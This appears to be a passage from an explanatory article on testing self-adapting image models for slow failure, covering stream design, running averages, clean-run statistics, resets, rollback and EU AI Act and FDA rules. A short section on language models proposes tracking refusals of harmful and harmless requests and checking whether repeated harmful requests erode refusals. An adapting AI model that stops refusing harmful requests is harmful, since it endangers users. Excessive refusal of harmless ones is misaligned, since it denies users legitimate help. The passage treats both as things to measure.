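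Labels are harder to obtain than computing time. Few owners have months of labelled pictures from the site, but they can apply artificial corruptions to labelled pictures held out of training. The labels stay valid, and the stream can be as long as the owner likes. Press and colleagues built CCC this way and point out that the same process can generate longer runs. Artificial corruptions won't reproduce everything at the site, so the owner should also test on real footage, labelling a random sample from each window.

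### Comparing the models window by window

Running the source model adds little time to a test. Sójka and colleagues timed several methods on 10,000 small CIFAR-10-C images. The source model took 3.4 seconds, RoTTA 27.7 and CoTTA 40.7, so including the source model would lengthen a test of either method by about a tenth.

The statistics-only version helps identify the cause of a gain or loss. Even with frozen teachers, which prevent most slow failures, learning gave lower accuracy than updating the statistics alone in 6 of 32 combinations of method, dataset and batch size. In those cases the owner could switch learning off and have a more accurate and safer model.

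Averaging over the whole run can hide a failure for a long time. Hoang and colleagues report EATA's error on each visit of the recurring ImageNet-C test, where the source model's error is always 82.0%. The last column gives the average error over all visits so far.

| Visit | EATA's error on this visit (%) | EATA's average error so far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
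| 4 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| 6 | 84.2 | 70.2 |
| 7 | 88.7 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 92.7 | 75.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| 10 | 96.9 | 79.5 |
| 11 | 97.7 | 81.1 |
| 12 | 98.1 | 82.5 |

EATA falls behind the source model on the sixth visit, but its running average stays better until the twelfth. A report that gave only the average would still rank EATA ahead on the eleventh visit, when it gets nearly 98% of pictures wrong. At 75,000 pictures per visit, this six-visit delay amounts to 450,000 pictures, or more than five days for the camera.

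A good start makes a running average slower to show a later failure, because later losses must first cancel out the early lead. In the same test, TRIBE fell behind the source model on the eleventh visit, but its running average stayed ahead until the eighteenth.

Each window needs enough pictures to keep chance differences small. If the two models disagree on 40% of pictures, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies over n pictures is at most √(0.4/n), which is about eight points for a batch of 64 and 0.9 for 5,000. A run contains many windows, so a few will look bad by chance. The owner could therefore define failure as two successive windows of 5,000 pictures in which the adapted model is more than two points worse.

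The windows should also contain similar conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared two appearances of the same corruption rather than the two halves of their 256-batch stream, because the halves contained different corruptions. Subtracting the source model's error corrects for much of this difference but not all of it, since adaptation helps more under some conditions than others.

### Choosing the conditions

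In short tests, Tent's average gain over the source model was 28.0 points on noise but only 5.1 on weather, which is the main problem for a roadside camera. The gain was 24.9 points at the highest severity and 4.0 at the lowest, and Tent lost 1.1 points on slightly brightened pictures. If a camera met only slight brightening and corruption of the highest severity, the severe conditions would have to occur about 4% of the time for Tent's gains to offset its losses. A test made up entirely of severe corruption would miss these losses, so the test streams should include mild and ordinary pictures in realistic proportions.

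The order of conditions can also change the result. When Press and colleagues ran Tent through ten different orders of the same ImageNet-C corruptions, its accuracy averaged 15.6% with a spread of 3.5 points. The source model scored 18.0%, so Tent probably beat it in some of those orders. An owner who tried only one order could have concluded that Tent was better than the source model or that it was worse.

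The test should also vary speed and the grouping of classes, for the same reason. The owner chooses the batch size, however, often to suit the available memory or the acceptable delay, so the test should use the released product's batch size and any others the product might switch to when pictures arrive slowly.

Repeated and non-repeated streams can give opposite answers. These are Sójka and colleagues' accuracies for CoTTA, in percent:

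| | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, batches of 64 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, batches of 10 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| Source model | 18.0 | 16.8 |

The two streams disagree at both batch sizes. Neither can stand in for the other, so a release test should include both kinds.

Repetition is most likely to mislead when the stream contains few pictures or conditions, because the model can adapt to those specifically. A simple check is to freeze the adapted model at the end and test it on new pictures under the same conditions. If it does much worse on these than on the repeated ones, some of its apparent gain won't carry over to the road.

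### Fixing the settings first

Trying many settings on the release streams weakens the result. Suppose every setting has a 50% chance of failing on any given stream, and the owner tests 20 settings on five streams each. If all the results are independent, any one setting has about a 3% chance of passing on all five streams, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 47%. That setting would look safe but still fail on half of all new streams. The owner should tune on one set of streams and keep another set for the release test.

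The streams used for tuning need to be long too. Sójka and colleagues tested a version of CoTTA without a teacher, in which the student learned from its own predictions. When they used labels to choose the learning rate on a single pass, accuracy over 20 passes averaged 26.7% across four datasets. Choosing it on the long streams raised the average to 40.6%.

### Extrapolating from early trends

It would save time to run a short test and extend the trend. The recurring test shows how unreliable this is:

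| Method and dataset | Early trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EATA, ImageNet-C | Visits 2 to 4 pointed to failure on visit 6 | It failed on visit 6 |
| TRIBE, ImageNet-C | Visits 1 to 3 pointed to failure around visit 29 | It failed on visit 11 |
| RMT, ImageNet-C | Error fell on every visit up to the eighth | Error then rose, but stayed below the source model's |
| TRIBE, CIFAR-100-C | Visits 10 to 15 pointed to failure on visit 17 | Error levelled off just below the source model's |

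RMT's error fell from 72.3% to 68.3% over the first eight visits, rose to 76.8% by the fourteenth, and ended at 74.7%. TRIBE's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 39.1% to 45.1% between the tenth and fifteenth visits, then stayed at about 45%, below the source model's 46.5%.

The forecast for EATA also depended on when someone made it. After two visits, EATA's error was falling, so a straight line through those points would never have risen to the source model's error.

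A worsening trend still gives the owner good reason to reject the method or extend the test, even though the decline may level off. A flat or improving trend is much weaker evidence that the method will stay stable, because RMT, TRIBE and EATA all had one before they deteriorated. The test should therefore run to its planned length even if the results in the early windows are good.

### What a clean result proves

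Suppose the owner completes 27 independent runs and the model never fails. If the chance of failure per run is p, the chance of 27 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁷. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 10.5%.

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 10.5% per run. If the supplier installed 1,000 cameras and each ran for as long as the test, about 105 could fail. A limit of 5% requires 59 clean runs, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

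CCC has 27 runs, but only nine at each difficulty. If a model gets through all nine without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at that difficulty is 28%. The nine runs also share only three orders of corruptions, so they may not be independent. If the order alone decided whether a model failed, they would count as three samples, and the limit would be 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the tested streams are a random sample of those the cameras will record. An owner can better meet this assumption by choosing the order, speed, severity and class mix of each run at random from the ranges expected at the sites. This also avoids testing every combination. Three levels of each factor would give 81 combinations, many of them rare in practice. Deliberately difficult runs are still worth adding, but are best counted separately.

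Clean runs, however many, put no upper limit on the failure rate in conditions the test left out. A scratched lens, a new type of vehicle or a hostile user could produce a stream unlike any of the 27 tested.

### The case for short tests and frequent resets

Full resets can avoid much of this work. Each interval starts from the same model, so the owner can test many short intervals instead of a few long runs. Hoang and colleagues' experiments with RoTTA show how well resets can work. The table gives RoTTA's error in percent.

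| Dataset and schedule | Visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, no resets | 24.6 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, reset after every visit | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| ImageNet-C, no resets | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet-C, reset after every visit | 67.0 | 67.5 |

With resets, the result on the twentieth visit was within half a point of the result on the first, so testing a single visit would have been enough for that stream. A real camera won't record the same day 20 times, so the owner needs to test on many different intervals.

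A test of a given length also contains more intervals if they are short. If the model resets every 1,000 updates, the 27 runs of CCC contain about 3,160 complete intervals. If these were independent and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.1% per interval. Neighbouring intervals contain similar corruptions, so the real limit is higher. The camera would go through 493 intervals a year, and even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad interval would be almost 40%. But a bad interval would last at most 18 hours, while a model without resets could stay bad until someone noticed.

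The short test has to use the reset interval planned for release. When Hoang and colleagues reset RoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, its error was 36.6% with resets every 1,000 images, 43.6% with every 10,000 and 35.4% with every 150,000. They don't explain why the error was so much higher at the middle interval.

Frequent full resets and many varied short tests are the better choice for a model owner with a limited budget. Methods that keep some learning through a reset, such as Adaptive and Selective Reset, still need a long test.

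### Rehearsing the alarm and the rollback

An alarm that has never gone off may not work, so the owner should trigger it on purpose before release. The simplest way is to multiply the learning rate by ten on a test copy of the model, which was enough to ruin CoTTA in Sójka and colleagues' experiments. But a sudden failure is easier to detect than a gradual one, so the owner should also replay a stream on which some version of the model failed slowly. In each test, the owner should count the pictures between the first failed window and the alarm. Replaying streams on which the model keeps working will show how often it gives false alarms.

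The rollback needs its own test because it has to restore the parameters and also clear the optimiser's state and any stored images. Afterwards, the model should give exactly the same answers as the source model on a fixed set of images. The two should also continue to match as they adapt, if they receive the same batches with the same random choices.

### Additional checks for language models

A test of a language model needs the same long run and fixed comparison, but it should track more than one score. Accuracy should count correct answers in any format, so that learning to put answers in a box isn't mistaken for better reasoning. The owner should also measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

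These checks have to continue for as many rounds as the deployment will have between resets, because an agent's safety can collapse late. They also need enough requests, calculated the same way as for clean runs. If a model refuses all of 299 randomly chosen harmful requests, the owner can be 95% confident that it would comply with no more than 1% of requests of that kind.

An adapting model could learn from the requests in a safety test and behave differently afterwards. To prevent this, the owner should copy the weights and memory at each checkpoint, test the copy with adaptation switched off, and then discard it. Testing a second copy that continues to adapt would show whether repeated harmful requests make it less likely to refuse.

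### Rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses models that keep adapting after deployment. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the accuracy and robustness rules for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure. These systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state their level of accuracy.

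A single accuracy figure isn't enough for an adapting model. If a supplier measured EATA only on its first visit to ImageNet-C, the published figure would soon be wrong. Consistent performance isn't enough either, since ROID was consistently worse than the source model on the recurring CIFAR-10-C test. A regulator could object that this isn't an appropriate level of accuracy, but Article 15 doesn't set a test length or require the supplier to compare the system with a version that never adapts.

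Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. It defines these as the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This fits a system whose decisions affect the data it later collects. In test-time adaptation, the model's predictions don't affect the camera's next pictures, but its errors affect later predictions through its updated parameters. Pseudo-labels could count as input because the model trains on them, but the wording is open to interpretation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions more generally.

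Part of the protocol closely matches the article, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A tested return to the source model would be one such plan. The Act also relies on monitoring after release, which Recital 155, as the AI Act Explorer reproduces it, calls key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

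These duties don't yet apply in December 2026. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. COBALT attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards. Those standards could specify how long to test an adapting system. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

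In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, comes closer to a fixed-model comparison than Article 15 does. For each planned change, it recommends comparing the modified device with the unmodified one. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set a minimum number of updates for a test.

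The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes, but it is easiest to apply when a manufacturer releases a few versions and can test each one. A model that adapts after every batch would produce about 117,000 versions in one CCC run, too many for the manufacturer to test before use. The plan would therefore have to cover the update process itself and limit how far and how long it may run. A comparison after one update, or after a few hundred, could satisfy the recommendation for that version and still miss a failure that occurs after 10,000 updates.
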